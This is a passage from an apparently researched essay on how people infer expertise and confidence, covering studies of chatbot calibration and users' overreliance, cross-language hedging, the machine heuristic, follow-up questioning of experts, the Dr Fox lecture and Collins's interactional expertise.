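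The exception has not held up well. Løhre and colleagues (2024) repeated one of the experiments, on restaurant recommendations, with 1,018 people. Certainty made experts more persuasive by 0.28 standard deviations, the opposite of the original finding. For non-experts the effect was 0.10, which chance could explain. This is only one replication, though a large one, and it gives no reason to expect that experts will be more persuasive if they voice doubt. The average effect across experts and non-experts was 0.18 standard deviations, which suggests that confidence has only a modest effect when people have other information, such as a description of the food and the reviewer's expertise. The effect was probably near its strongest in the shapes experiments, where partners had almost nothing else to go on.

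Differences between listeners may be a better-founded exception. In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, Palmeira and Heath (2025) gave people the Cognitive Reflection Test, which consists of short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. People who did poorly on the test took high confidence as a sign of expertise. Those who did well tended to take it as a sign of incompetence and rated moderately confident forecasters as more expert, unless the situation suggested that certainty was justified. The pattern appeared in forecasts about finance, product performance and sport.

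The reflective listeners' judgement makes sense in those fields. Nobody can be 99% sure which of two well-matched teams will win, so a forecaster who claims to be shows that he doesn't understand the problem. Being 99% sure that the sun will rise tomorrow wouldn't count against him. But listeners can apply this test only if they know how predictable the subject is, which itself takes expertise. The knee patient may not know whether a surgeon could justifiably be 90% sure of the outcome of her operation.

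Palmeira and Heath also found that forecasters who made several predictions seemed more expert when their confidence varied. Forecasters could even seem more expert with lower average confidence, provided that it varied more. Variation is useful if forecasters are surer about the predictions that come true, but they can also vary their confidence at random and look discerning until someone compares their confidence with their results. That comparison requires the kind of record that Price and Stone's participants had but did not use.

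## Confidence in the answers of AI systems

The knee patient might also ask a chatbot her question. Chatbots run on language models, AI systems that developers train on text to produce likely continuations. The patient had to consider both how sure the surgeon felt and how sure he sounded. A chatbot's answer involves three separate quantities: the probability the model assigns to it internally, the confidence its wording expresses, and the confidence the user attributes to the chatbot.

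A language model calculates a probability for every possible next piece of text. Suppose a multiple-choice question has the options A, B, C and D, and the model gives those four letters probabilities of 0.12, 0.09, 0.23 and 0.06. These add up to 0.50, so C's probability among the four options is 0.23 divided by 0.50, or 0.46. Researchers call this the model's confidence, although it implies no feeling of certainty. Chatbots do not usually display this number.

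*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) gives an invented example in which a model assigns answer C a probability of 0.46, then explains why the answer is C. A user who reads the explanation thinks C is 95% likely to be correct, but the correct answer is A. Over 100 answers like this one, a well-calibrated model would be right 46 times, while the user would expect about 95 right answers. If she checks only the answers she thinks are less than 80% likely to be right, she will check none of them and act on 54 wrong ones.

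Attributed confidence can mean either how sure the system seems or how likely the user thinks it is to be right. People usually think a source that seems sure is likely to be right, but a doctor listening to a surgeon might think him both certain and mistaken. Steyvers and colleagues asked people how likely an answer was to be right, while other researchers have asked how sure a machine seemed.

### What users can tell from an explanation

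The first experiment by Steyvers and colleagues tested three models with 122 participants. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions in a few words. For the trivia, the researchers asked the model whether its answer was true or false, and took the probability it gave to "true" as its confidence. Each participant read 40 questions with the model's answers and explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct.

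The researchers scored these estimates in two ways. The first, calibration error, sorts answers into groups by the confidence that people gave them and compares confidence with accuracy in each group:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group × |average confidence − share correct|)

Suppose a user rates 80 of 100 answers as 90% likely to be right, and 60% of those are right. She rates the other 20 as 50% likely to be right, and 40% of those are right. Her calibration error is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.26. The second score, discrimination, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination.

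| Model and source of the estimate | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5: the model's own probability | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| GPT-3.5: users reading its usual explanations | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2: the model's own probability | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| PaLM2: users reading its usual explanations | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o: the model's own probability | 0.14 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o: users reading its usual explanations | 0.17 | 0.59 |

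On the exam questions, users mostly overestimated how many answers were right. On the trivia questions, their calibration was only slightly worse than the model's. But for all three models, the model's own probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones far better than users did. The explanations conveyed very little of the models' information about which answers were doubtful. Users who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better than the rest.

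Two features of the experiment may have widened these gaps. First, the researchers chose questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, which made the questions harder than usual. GPT-4o was right on 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions but on only 63% of those that participants saw, so a user who expected 85% would have been right about the larger set but overconfident in the experiment. The selection can't explain the result for PaLM2, which was right on 51% of the full set of exam questions and 50% of the selected ones. Second, the researchers told the model what its answer was and asked it to explain that answer, so the explanation was unlikely to discuss the alternatives at length. Training on human ratings may also favour confident wording.

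### Wording that admits doubt

If the problem is that explanations leave out uncertainty, developers could have the model state it. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found in *Relying on the Unreliable* that publicly available models seldom expressed uncertainty unprompted, even when they were wrong. Explicit instructions could make the models state their confidence, but an average of 47% of their confident answers were then wrong.

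In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested how hedging affects users in a preregistered experiment with 404 people. When answers began with a first-person hedge like the one in the title, participants had less confidence in the system, agreed with it less often and answered more questions correctly. An exploratory analysis suggested that they followed fewer wrong answers, though they still followed some. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. This is limited evidence for preferring first-person hedges, because a significant effect and a non-significant one may not differ significantly. Microsoft now gives first-person hedges as an example in its design guidance, and warns that measures against overreliance can backfire.

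A chatbot that hedges every answer will make people rely less on its right answers as well as its wrong ones, and a model can produce a hedge for any answer. In a second experiment, with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues instructed the models to word their answers as sure, somewhat sure or not sure, regardless of their internal probability. One question asked what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together. GPT-3.5 had correctly chosen "velocity", but when it was instructed to explain very briefly why it was not sure, it gave a bad reason for doubt and ended by naming a different answer as correct.

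Participants' confidence in an answer depended strongly on its wording. It was lowest for "not sure" answers and highest for "sure" ones, for every model and both kinds of question. Participants also trusted answers with long explanations more than those with short ones, and trusted answers with no explanation least. For GPT-3.5, the typical long explanation had 115 words and the typical short one 34, while the version with no explanation gave only the answer and the model's stated confidence. The extra text did not help participants to spot errors, as their discrimination between correct and incorrect answers was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

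The researchers then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's probability. For GPT-3.5, they kept only the cases where participants had seen "not sure" for a probability up to 0.65, "somewhat sure" for 0.65 to 0.75, or "sure" for anything higher. In these cases, users' calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.15 and their discrimination rose from 0.59 to 0.69. Discrimination also reached 0.69 for GPT-4o and 0.65 for PaLM2. These estimates are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the cut-offs that gave the best scores on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, users' calibration error with GPT-3.5 was 0.20 and their discrimination was 0.65, still an improvement. No participant used a chatbot whose wording consistently matched its probabilities, so the experiment can't show whether people would learn to rely on the wording or ignore it.

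Matching the wording to the probability helped participants in the exam-question experiments judge the model's answers, but it did not make their own answers more accurate, because they knew too little to replace an answer that they rightly doubted. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time. The researchers had barred outside help on the trivia questions, but people at home can look things up. "I'm not sure" would help the knee patient mainly by prompting them to ask someone else.

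People who can work on a problem themselves have more to gain. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, a 2026 conference paper, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues had 184 people each solve 20 logic puzzles. After choosing one of five answers, participants saw advice that appeared to come from an AI system, labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The researchers had scripted the advice to be right on 10 puzzles. The confidence label was appropriate on eight puzzles (high for right advice or low for wrong advice), misleading on seven and medium on five.

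Appropriate labels raised accuracy by 20 percentage points over people's first answers, and misleading ones raised it by 2. Misleading labels did no net harm, even though high confidence led people to accept wrong advice and low confidence led them to reject right advice. In an earlier pilot, people solved only about 26% of the puzzles alone, so someone who followed confident wrong advice was usually replacing one wrong answer with another. Misleading labels could do more damage on problems that people normally get right. The two conditions used different puzzles in a fixed order, so differences in difficulty may account for part of the gap between them.

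Participants rated the usefulness of each piece of advice on a four-point scale. High-confidence advice scored 2.48 and low-confidence advice 1.87, a difference of 0.61. Appropriately labelled advice scored 2.21 and misleadingly labelled advice 2.09, a difference of only 0.12. A developer relying on these ratings would learn much more about how to please users than how to inform them.

However, accurate labels may not always be best. Fregosi and colleagues cite work by Kailas Vodrahalli and others, who found that people sometimes decide better when an AI system appears more confident than it should, because they interpret probabilities poorly. If users discount good advice too heavily, overstating the system's confidence can correct for that. But the designer has to know in advance how much users will discount the advice, and the method fails badly when the advice is wrong.

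### The same wording in different languages

The effect of a hedge also depends on local habits of speech. Japanese speakers commonly use phrases like "I think" or "maybe" where German speakers would use firmer ones. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) tested GPT-4o and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 on 7,494 exam questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. They gave the models examples containing both certain and uncertain phrases, so that the answers would express some degree of confidence.

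The models broadly followed each language's conventions. In Japanese, 59% of GPT-4o's expressions of confidence were weak, while in Mandarin 80% were strong. Strongly worded answers were often wrong in every language. The researchers then asked bilingual speakers, 45 for each language other than English and Mandarin, to answer hard geography questions with an AI system's help. Participants saw only the opening of each answer, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the system or look the answer up.

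| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly worded answers that were wrong, GPT-4o | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Strongly worded answers that were wrong, smaller Llama 3.1 | 38% | 63% | 77% | 70% |
| How often people relied on strong wording | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| Estimated risk of relying on a wrong answer, GPT-4o | 7% | 9% | 10% | 12% |
| Estimated risk of relying on a wrong answer, smaller Llama 3.1 | 25% | 34% | 48% | 55% |

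More hedging in Japanese did not protect Japanese speakers from relying too much on the answers. The same people were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English, presumably because a Japanese hedge is often just politeness. A developer who tuned a chatbot's hedges on English speakers would therefore misjudge their effect in Japan.

Rathi and colleagues calculated the last two rows of the table by multiplying the error rate on exam questions by the rate of reliance measured on geography questions. Nobody in the study relied on an actual wrong answer. The product is accurate only if people are as likely to rely on a strongly worded answer when it is wrong as when it is right. That is plausible when they see only the opening words, but a full answer might contain something that reveals the error.

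Strong wording was also a better sign of accuracy for GPT-4o than for the smaller Llama model. In English, about 89% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were right, compared with 81% of its answers overall. For Llama, the figures were 62% and 59%, so a user could learn almost nothing from its tone. Users' behaviour makes this worse. They relied on plain answers ("The answer is...") even more than on strongly worded ones, so a chatbot can get people to rely on it without using any words of certainty.

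### What more accurate models change

All these measurements come from models released between 2022 and 2024. The models of 2026 get far more such questions right, so the old error rates don't apply to them. But higher accuracy does not by itself make their wording more informative, and the two scores that Steyvers and colleagues used show why.

If a chatbot words every answer so that users think it is 95% sure, but it is right 60% of the time, the users' calibration error is 0.35. If a new version keeps the same tone and is right 93% of the time, the error falls to 0.02. In both cases, users' discrimination (their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones) is 0.5, which is no better than chance, because the chatbot sounds equally sure of every answer. More accurate models can therefore close the calibration gap without changing how they express confidence, but discrimination improves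 only if they word wrong answers differently from right ones.

The remaining errors also become harder to catch. Someone who checks answers at random will find a mistake about once in 2.5 checks with the old version and about once in 14 with the new one, so most people will sensibly check less often. A test of whether users can still spot the errors would have to compare how a model words its right and wrong answers, and measure whether users notice any difference.

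### Confidence that people read into machines

Users' expectations can also raise the confidence they attribute to a machine before it has said anything. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven preregistered experiments on this, in which the agents used no words. In the first, participants practised deciding which of two grainy images contained a faint striped pattern. They then watched two other agents make the same kind of choice and rated how confident the agent seemed each time, from 0 to 100. The researchers presented one agent as a person and the other as a robot, but generated the behaviour of both from the same record of an earlier human participant, so the two were equally accurate and equally fast on average.

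Participants were quite good at judging an agent's confidence from its behaviour. They rated an agent as more confident when it answered faster, and when it chose correctly (55 points) rather than wrongly (45). Easy images raised the ratings when the agent chose correctly, but slightly lowered them when it chose wrongly. People's confidence in their own choices follows the same pattern, perhaps because they are more likely to notice a mistake on an easy task.

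But they also rated the robot as more confident than the person by 8.5 points, not much less than the difference between right and wrong choices. The second experiment replaced the human record with the accuracy of a simple image-recognition program and very quick, regular response times. The third dropped the pictures of the agents and called the machine a computer algorithm. The fourth and sixth used different tasks.

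| Task | Participants | Label for the machine | Machine's confidence | Person's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a pattern, human-like behaviour | 113 | Robot | 54.2 | 45.7 |
| Finding a pattern, machine-like behaviour | 109 | Robot | 64.2 | 52.1 |
| Finding a pattern, machine-like behaviour | 56 | Computer algorithm | 56.8 | 48.0 |
| Comparing the populations of two countries | 59 | Computer algorithm | 63.2 | 59.1 |
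| Naming the emotion on a face | 60 | Computer algorithm | 69.9 | 70.3 |

The effect was about half as large for populations as for patterns. For emotions there was no significant difference overall, but ratings depended on which agent participants watched first. Those who watched the algorithm first thought the person more confident (73 against 69), and those who watched the person first thought the algorithm more confident (71 against 67). Colombatto and Fleming suggest that seeing people make surprising choices improved participants' opinion of the algorithm, but that would explain only the second group's ratings. A simpler possibility is that ratings rose during the task, as they did within each half, which would favour whichever agent came second.

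A machine may seem surer than a person who behaves identically. One possible reason is what the communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar called the "machine heuristic", the rule of thumb that machines are more objective and accurate than people. People ask whether a source is competent and whether it is unbiased. A machine seems competent because people associate it with calculation, and unbiased because it has no commission to earn or pride to protect. The rule works well for a pocket calculator but is less reliable for a chatbot, which can be fluent and wrong, and whose owner may have interests even though the software has none.

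The seventh experiment tested whether believing that an algorithm is accurate makes people see it as more confident. Participants watched two algorithms, with feedback, while one was right 79% of the time and the other 54%. The researchers then made both equally accurate and removed the feedback. Participants still rated the formerly better algorithm as more confident, by 3.8 points. Only the first phase distinguished the two algorithms, so a belief about accuracy must have raised the confidence participants attributed to the better one. Beliefs about accuracy could also explain why the effect disappeared for emotions, where people may expect less of a machine. The experiment did not test the belief that machines are impartial. The 3.8-point difference is also less than half of the robot's advantage in the first experiment, so there may be other causes, or people may hold stronger beliefs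 about machines than a few minutes of watching can create.

The machine's advantage was largest at the start and shrank as participants watched it make mistakes, though it did not vanish. Colombatto and Fleming also cite research by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues showing that people can come to avoid algorithms after seeing them err, even algorithms that outperform humans. The machine heuristic is therefore better understood as a starting assumption that experience can overturn.

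In the fifth experiment, 52 participants looked for the pattern themselves, then learned what another person or an algorithm had chosen and could change their answer. When the adviser disagreed, they changed it 29.5% of the time, and the paper reports that they did so more often for the algorithm. The size of this effect is unclear because the paper's figures seem inconsistent. Its averages, 1.87 for the algorithm and 0.45 for the person, appear to be on the usual log-odds scale, where they would mean that participants changed their answers in 87% and 61% of disagreements. Both rates are far above the overall 29.5%. Participants also rated the algorithm as more trustworthy and more competent, which is consistent with changing their answers more often for it. But the experiment did not measure how confident the advisers seemed, so people may have deferred to the algorithm simply because they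 thought it more likely to be right.

The machines in these experiments were anonymous robots or algorithms that made choices without using words, not chatbots. The researchers planned five of the seven experiments within five months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and people who have since argued with a chatbot about a wrong answer may start from different beliefs. The results show that a label alone can change how confident identical behaviour seems, but it is still unknown how much the label adds when people can also read a chatbot's own wording.

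### Fast answers and slow answers

Speed was one of the strongest cues in these experiments. People judged faster choices to be more confident, whether the choices were about patterns, populations or emotions. In the first experiment, speed affected ratings of the robot about a quarter more than ratings of the person. This inference is reasonable between people, who tend to answer quickly when they are sure. The robot's response times in the first experiment came from a human, so they did carry some information. In the second and third experiments, response times varied at random around a quarter of a second, regardless of how difficult the image was.

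A chatbot's delay has other causes, including the length of its answer and how busy the company's computers are. Many chatbots also generate intermediate reasoning before they answer a hard question. This delay may reflect how hard the question is, but it doesn't mean the same thing as a surgeon's pause.

Users could interpret a chatbot's slow answer as hesitation, which should make it seem less sure, or as effort, which may make it seem more careful and therefore more reliable. Colombatto and Fleming cite evidence that people infer mental effort from response times. Their experiments support the hesitation interpretation, but they used a task in which thinking longer has no obvious benefit. When a person has to pick out a faint pattern, a delay suggests that the pattern is hard to see. But when the knee patient has typed three paragraphs about her symptoms, an instant reply may look careless,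 and a reply after half a minute may look considered.

Both interpretations can be true of the same answer if people judge a slow chatbot to be less sure at first but more likely to be right in the end. An experiment to test this would have to give people identical answers after different delays and ask separately how sure the system seemed, how carefully it had worked and how likely it was to be right. Whatever the result, a developer could easily exploit it, because delaying an answer takes almost no effort and users cannot tell a delay spent on computation from one added for effect.

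## Willingness to go deeper as a cue between people

The knee patient can judge her surgeon by how he answers questions as well as by his tone. She can ask why he would operate before she has tried six months of exercises, what he will do inside the joint, and why that should stop the pain. Willingness to go deeper is a source's readiness to answer such follow-up questions with reasons, detail and mechanisms. The patient can observe it, at least roughly, by noticing whether each answer adds something to the one before.

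People easily confuse willingness to go deeper with talking at length, fluently or in jargon. When a patient asks a surgeon why her knee hurts, he may speak for ten minutes and then end the appointment, but she still won't know how he handles further questions. If he tells her that her knee locks when she turns because a loose flap of cartilage catches in the joint, he has gone deeper in a single sentence, even if he speaks haltingly while he looks for words she will understand. Jargon often takes the place of an explanation. If he replies that she has "degenerative joint pathology", he has only renamed her complaint.

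A person can also explain a subject in depth and be wrong about it. A seventeenth-century physician could have explained for hours how bleeding restored the balance of a patient's humours, and answered every question he was asked. Goldman distinguishes a field's primary questions, such as whether bleeding cures fevers, from its secondary questions, which concern the existing evidence and what prominent researchers make of it. An expert in the strong sense knows a great deal about both. Goldman concedes that there may also be a weak sense, which would include people like the physician, who know only the secondary questions well and may be largely wrong about the primary ones. Good answers to follow-up questions are fairly direct evidence of weak expertise, but they are evidence of strong expertise only if the field's answers to its primary questions are right.

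### Why bluffers run out of answers

Someone who has memorised a conclusion and a reason or two can state them as well as the person who worked them out, but has to repeat himself, change the subject or make something up after two or three questions. Preparing for more questions takes a lot of work because they branch. If every answer invites three new questions, a script for an opening question and three more rounds needs 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 answers, although the listener will hear only four of them. A surgeon who understands how a joint works can give any of the 40 when asked. The cue therefore takes a person far more effort to fake than to produce honestly, though this may not be true of a language model.

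Bayes' rule shows roughly how much a listener can learn from each question. Suppose, as before, that 20% of advisers are experts. Suppose also that an expert can answer 95% of the questions a listener might ask, and that a bluffer has prepared for 60% of them. These figures are invented.

| Follow-up questions answered | Experts who get this far | Bluffers who get this far | Chance that the adviser is an expert |
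|---|---|---|---|
| None asked | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| 1 | 95% | 60% | 28% |
| 3 | 86% | 22% | 50% |
| 5 | 77% | 8% | 71% |

A person questioning an adviser learns very little about his expertise from one question, but a lot from five. The calculation behind this assumes that he cannot steer her towards questions he has prepared for, and that she can tell an answer from an evasion. If she mistakes half of failures for answers, an adviser who seems to answer all five questions has only a 40% chance of being an expert.

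Some interviewers use this method deliberately. Farnam Street, a website about decision-making, quotes Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, as saying that he asks job applicants which problems they worked on and how they solved them. In his view, people who solved a problem can answer at several levels, down to the smallest practical details, while people who didn't will get stuck. Suppose an applicant says that she halved the time a website took to load. The interviewer can ask what was slow, then how she found out, then what she tried first and why it failed. Someone who only attended the project meetings could probably say what was slow but would struggle to explain why the first attempt failed.

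This is a practitioner's claim, and Musk offers no data for it. An employer rarely learns how the rejected applicants would have done, so he could believe in a useless question for years. A colleague who watched the work closely might pass, and the person who did it might fail because they have forgotten the details, although Musk thinks nobody forgets a problem they struggled with. Still, unlike the knee patient, the interviewer often knows the field well enough to recognise a bad answer, and he is asking about events that the applicant's former colleagues could confirm. The question is also useful when track records are short. Farnam Street notes that managers of identical ability will show quite different results over a short period, so a couple of good years may only reflect luck.

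Thora Tenbrink, who studies how people express their thoughts in language, gives similar advice to the general public in *How to tell if someone is an expert*. She says that experts know more details and readily supply them, while people without real knowledge have to stay on the surface and may repeat the same general message. Repetition can make them more convincing, because people tend to believe what they hear often. She reports no experiment on whether listeners who judge by depth choose better advisers. Depth can also be hard to judge, because experts run out of answers too when the questions reach something nobody knows. Tenbrink's distinction between "I am uncertain" and "It is uncertain" helps here. A surgeon might tell a patient that no trial has followed people like her for more than five years. He has reached the limit of the evidence, but to her he may sound just like a bluffer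 who has nothing more to say. She can ask why nobody knows, which the surgeon should be able to explain.

### Winning an argument as evidence of expertise

So far the patient has asked the questions herself, but if the surgeon and the rheumatologist argued in front of her, they could ask each other far better ones. Goldman describes two ways she might learn from such a debate. In "direct argumentative justification", she comes to believe a doctor's conclusion because she has good reason to believe his premises and can see that they support it. She can seldom do this, since she can't assess most of the premises. In "indirect argumentative justification", she infers from how a doctor argues that he probably has more expertise, and therefore that his conclusion is more likely to be true.

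Goldman's proposed sign of expertise is "dialectical superiority". The rheumatologist offers an apparent rebuttal whenever the surgeon gives evidence for operating, but the surgeon never manages to rebut her evidence for exercise. The patient can see who has replied to what, even though he cannot tell whether the rebuttals are sound. The rheumatologist's greater expertise would explain this pattern, so the pattern is some evidence that she has it. Goldman calls this an inference to the best explanation, and it is weaker if another explanation is plausible, such as that the rheumatologist debates more often.

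Goldman considers speed and polish much weaker evidence. A quick, smooth reply may mean that a doctor already knew the objection and had thought out an answer. But debating practice or coaching can produce the same polish, which is why he calls the proper use of indirect justification a very delicate matter.

Suppose a company that makes artificial knees is defending a lawsuit, and its lawyers have spent a week rehearsing their medical expert on the 40 most likely questions. In court he answers all of them immediately, clearly and patiently. The jurors can learn almost nothing from his speed, because coaching would have made a mediocre expert nearly as fast. They would learn more from his answer to a question outside the 40, and a pause to think first would not count against him. But the jurors don't know which questions he rehearsed, and in many courts they cannot ask their own. They depend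 on the opposing lawyer, who needs her own expert to find a question that the witness has not prepared for.

Another weakness of dialectical superiority is that Goldman's novice can see when someone has offered a rebuttal but can't judge whether it is any good. Coaching makes this weakness worse. Someone willing to say anything can always offer a rebuttal. An honest expert will sometimes admit that the other side has a point, and a listener who counts unanswered objections will judge her less expert for it.

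### Whether explanations make people seem more expert

Experiments support the idea that people infer expertise from arguments. In *The Use of Heuristics in Persuasion*, Reimer, Mata and Stoecklin (2004) gave 97 psychology students at the University of Basel a made-up magazine article proposing a change to their course requirements. The article described its author as either a psychology student finishing his master's degree or a younger chemistry student. It gave either six strong arguments, such as that classes in other subjects improve graduates' job prospects, or six weak ones, such as that students would no longer have to walk to the anatomy department.

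Students then rated the author's expertise from −4 to +4.

| | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology student finishing his master's | 1.84 | 0.02 |
| Younger chemistry student | 0.96 | −0.50 |

Strong arguments raised the rating by about 1.6 points on average, and the better description raised it by about 0.7. The two descriptions were not very different, but Reimer and colleagues point to the same pattern in a 1981 experiment by Petty, Cacioppo and a colleague, where the descriptions differed far more. A proposal for compulsory exams came either from a commission chaired by a Princeton professor or from a high-school class. The experimenters asked participants how qualified the author was to speak on the topic, regardless of what they thought of the message. The quality of the arguments still affected the answers much more than the description did (the F statistics,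 which show how clearly an effect stands out from chance variation, were 39.20 for the arguments and 4.86 for the description).

Reimer and colleagues suggest that people who seem to be judging arguments on their merits may partly be using them to decide whether the author is an expert, and then trusting the expert. Their data give this limited support, since the link between argument quality and students' opinions fell only from .60 to .54 when the researchers controlled for perceived expertise. They also point out that these are correlations, which could have other causal explanations. The participants were judging arguments about their own studies, so they could recognise a weak one, whereas the knee patient can only go by what seems strong to her.

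Other research looks at causal explanations. Tobin and Raymundo (2009), in *Persuasion by Causal Arguments*, contrast two ways of supporting the claim that casinos attract people who can least afford to gamble. A speaker can cite the statistic that low-income people make up about 78% of the crowd at the slot machines, or explain that gambling offers poor people a chance to escape financial hardship. In research they review, Slusher and Anderson found that causal arguments taught people more effectively than statistical ones about how AIDS spreads. People who began with opposing beliefs discounted statistical evidence but not causal explanations. Another study found that people thought better of an invented flu drug, and were more inclined to ask their doctor about it, when its advertisement gave reasons for each claimed benefit. For example, it called the drug convenient "because it requires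 only three oral doses per season". The reasons helped even when the advertisement also listed the drug's drawbacks. Earlier work found that once people have explained to themselves why two things are related, they go on believing in the relationship even after the original evidence is discredited.

These findings concern whether people accept a claim, not whether they think its source is an expert. Tobin and Raymundo measured both, and their first experiment counts somewhat against Reimer and colleagues. The 97 students left after exclusions had read causal arguments by a "Dr. Jason Phillips" against a longer spring break. Strong arguments did not make him seem significantly more knowledgeable than weak ones did. But every participant had read that he had done 25 years of research and written five books, which left little room for the arguments to make him seem more knowledgeable. The strong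 and weak arguments also differed mainly in how bad the predicted consequences were (lower grades or less time for email), rather than in how well he reasoned.

None of these participants could ask the author anything. The experiments show that written explanations can raise an author's standing, but they don't measure the effect of answering a follow-up question.

An experiment with mock jurors comes closer. Bell's *Are People Influenced by Trivial Details?* describes how Bell and Loftus (1989) had college students read a summary of a criminal case in which two eyewitnesses disagreed about whether the defendant was the culprit. The defence witness recalled that the culprit had dropped either "a few store items" or "a box of Milk Duds and a can of Diet Pepsi". In some versions, nobody asked the prosecution witness about these items, and the extra detail had no significant effect on judgements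 of guilt. In others, the prosecution witness was asked and said she could not remember them. In those versions, 47% of the jurors found the defendant guilty when the defence witness had been vague, but only 6% did when the defence witness had named the sweets and the drink.

So the detail made a large difference only when questioning had shown that the other witness couldn't match it. Jurors also rated the more detailed witness as having a better memory for the culprit's face, which would explain the verdicts. But memory for details may be a sign of worse memory for the face. Bell cites a 1981 study by Wells and Leippe in which people who correctly identified a culprit remembered peripheral details less accurately, perhaps because they had been looking at his face. The effect of trivial detail is also not reliable, since four later studies by Bell and Jones found no significant effect on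 how honest people seemed. Still, the 1989 result illustrates a risk in judging people by their answers to follow-up questions. When a source can't answer one, listeners may take that as a sign of general ignorance, even if the question has little to do with the matter they are deciding.

### The Dr Fox lecture

In a study published in 1973, Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly made the best-known attempt to fake expertise in front of an educated audience. They hired a professional actor to lecture on "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education". According to *Forførende entusiasme* (Strømsø, 2016), a Norwegian review of the research that followed, they rewrote a popular science article on game theory to include plenty of ambiguities, invented concepts, false inferences and contradictions. The actor added lively gestures, jokes and references to unrelated subjects.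 The organisers introduced him as Dr Myron L. Fox, an authority on applying mathematics to human behaviour.

Dr. Fox spoke for an hour and then took part in a 30-minute discussion. According to Knight (1977), in *The Dr. Fox Effect*, the researchers had contrived his answers as carefully as the lecture. His audiences totalled 55 psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers, educators and administrators. Armstrong (1980) reports that they found the lecture clear and stimulating and that none realised it was nonsense. Some claimed to have read his publications.

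The discussion matters most here because it gave listeners a chance to ask a question that would expose Fox. But Strømsø explains that the researchers filmed the first session and showed the film to the other two groups. *Footage of the Michael Fox lecture*, an online discussion of the study, gives the group sizes as 11, 11 and 33, which implies that only 11 of the 55 listeners could have questioned him in person. Strømsø does not record what they asked. A bluffer got through half an hour of questions from a small audience that had been told he was an authority and had no reason to test him, which is a much weaker result than surviving a hostile cross-examination.

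The questionnaire was also a poor test of whether the audience had been fooled. It asked, for instance, whether Fox seemed interested in his subject, used enough examples and presented his material in an interesting way. A reader in the same online thread points out that most of these items could be true of a nonsensical lecture. A listener who had understood nothing could still honestly say that Fox seemed interested. The study had no comparison group and did not test what the audience had learned.

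Ware and Reed Williams answered some of these criticisms with a controlled experiment in 1975. An actor recorded six versions of a lecture on a medical topic. He covered many, some or few of the relevant points, and delivered each level of content once with enthusiasm and once without. According to the study's abstract, which Discover magazine reproduced, 207 students rated the lectures and took a 26-item test. When the actor was dull, students gave higher ratings to lectures with more content. When he was enthusiastic, they rated him equally well however little he covered, but they still scored lower on the test when he covered less. Enthusiasm also improved test scores, which suggests that a lively manner can help students learn as well as mislead them.

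Later studies found a narrower effect. Strømsø describes a 1979 experiment by Perry, Abrami and Leventhal with a real professor, in which students had a week to study related texts. The researchers concluded that the effect appeared in only one of four groups. In 1982, Marsh and Ware reanalysed the earlier data and separated the overall rating into at least five parts. They found that the lecturer's enthusiasm affected only how enthusiastic he seemed to students, while the content affected how knowledgeable he seemed. Among students promised money for good test results, only content made a difference. This fits Chaiken's view that people attend to substance when they have something at stake. But Meier and Feldhusen had found in an experiment that enthusiasm raised every part of the rating, so the evidence is mixed on whether a lively manner makes a lecturer seem more knowledgeable.

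In *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, Peer and Babad (2014) used the original film and questionnaire with groups of university students under different conditions. Kurtz (2014) reports in *Reevaluating ‘Dr. Fox Effect,’ Study Finds Students Can Spot a Nonsensical Lecture* that they left out the flattering introduction, reworded the questions negatively and warned students about the tendency to agree with any statement. Students still rated Fox favourably. Even students who had studied game theory found him engaging, though they made clear in conversation that they thought the content was meaningless.

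Peer and Babad then asked the students whether they had learned anything, which the 1973 questionnaire had not done. Most said no, and Peer and Babad concluded that the lecture had entertained students without deceiving them. Kurtz writes that "almost all" of them denied having learned anything, but Strømsø looked at the figures more closely and found that about 30% thought they had learned something. A speaker who can give three in ten listeners that impression after an hour of contradictions is still quite persuasive, although most of the audience could tell that they had learned nothing once someone asked them.

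Many of the academics who spread the story had not looked closely at the evidence. Kurtz reports that the researcher Mikhail Simkin wrote to 70 authors who had cited the 1973 article. Of the 48 who replied, five had watched the film. Babad had also cited the study without watching the film, and says that seeing it changed his mind.

### Fluency without the ability to practise

Fox had almost no knowledge of his subject. The sociologist Harry Collins has described outsiders who know much more and have what he calls interactional expertise. They have talked with a field's specialists for so long that they speak the language fluently, follow the disputes and can answer questions as a specialist would, but they cannot do the specialists' work. Collins calls the ability to do that work contributory expertise.

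Collins had spent decades among the physicists who search for gravitational waves, faint ripples in space produced by events such as colliding black holes. He could not have built a detector or done the mathematics. In a test reported in 2006, he and a gravitational-wave physicist each wrote answers to seven questions about the field. Nine researchers in the field then read both sets and tried to identify the physicist's. Seven could not decide, and two chose Collins's.

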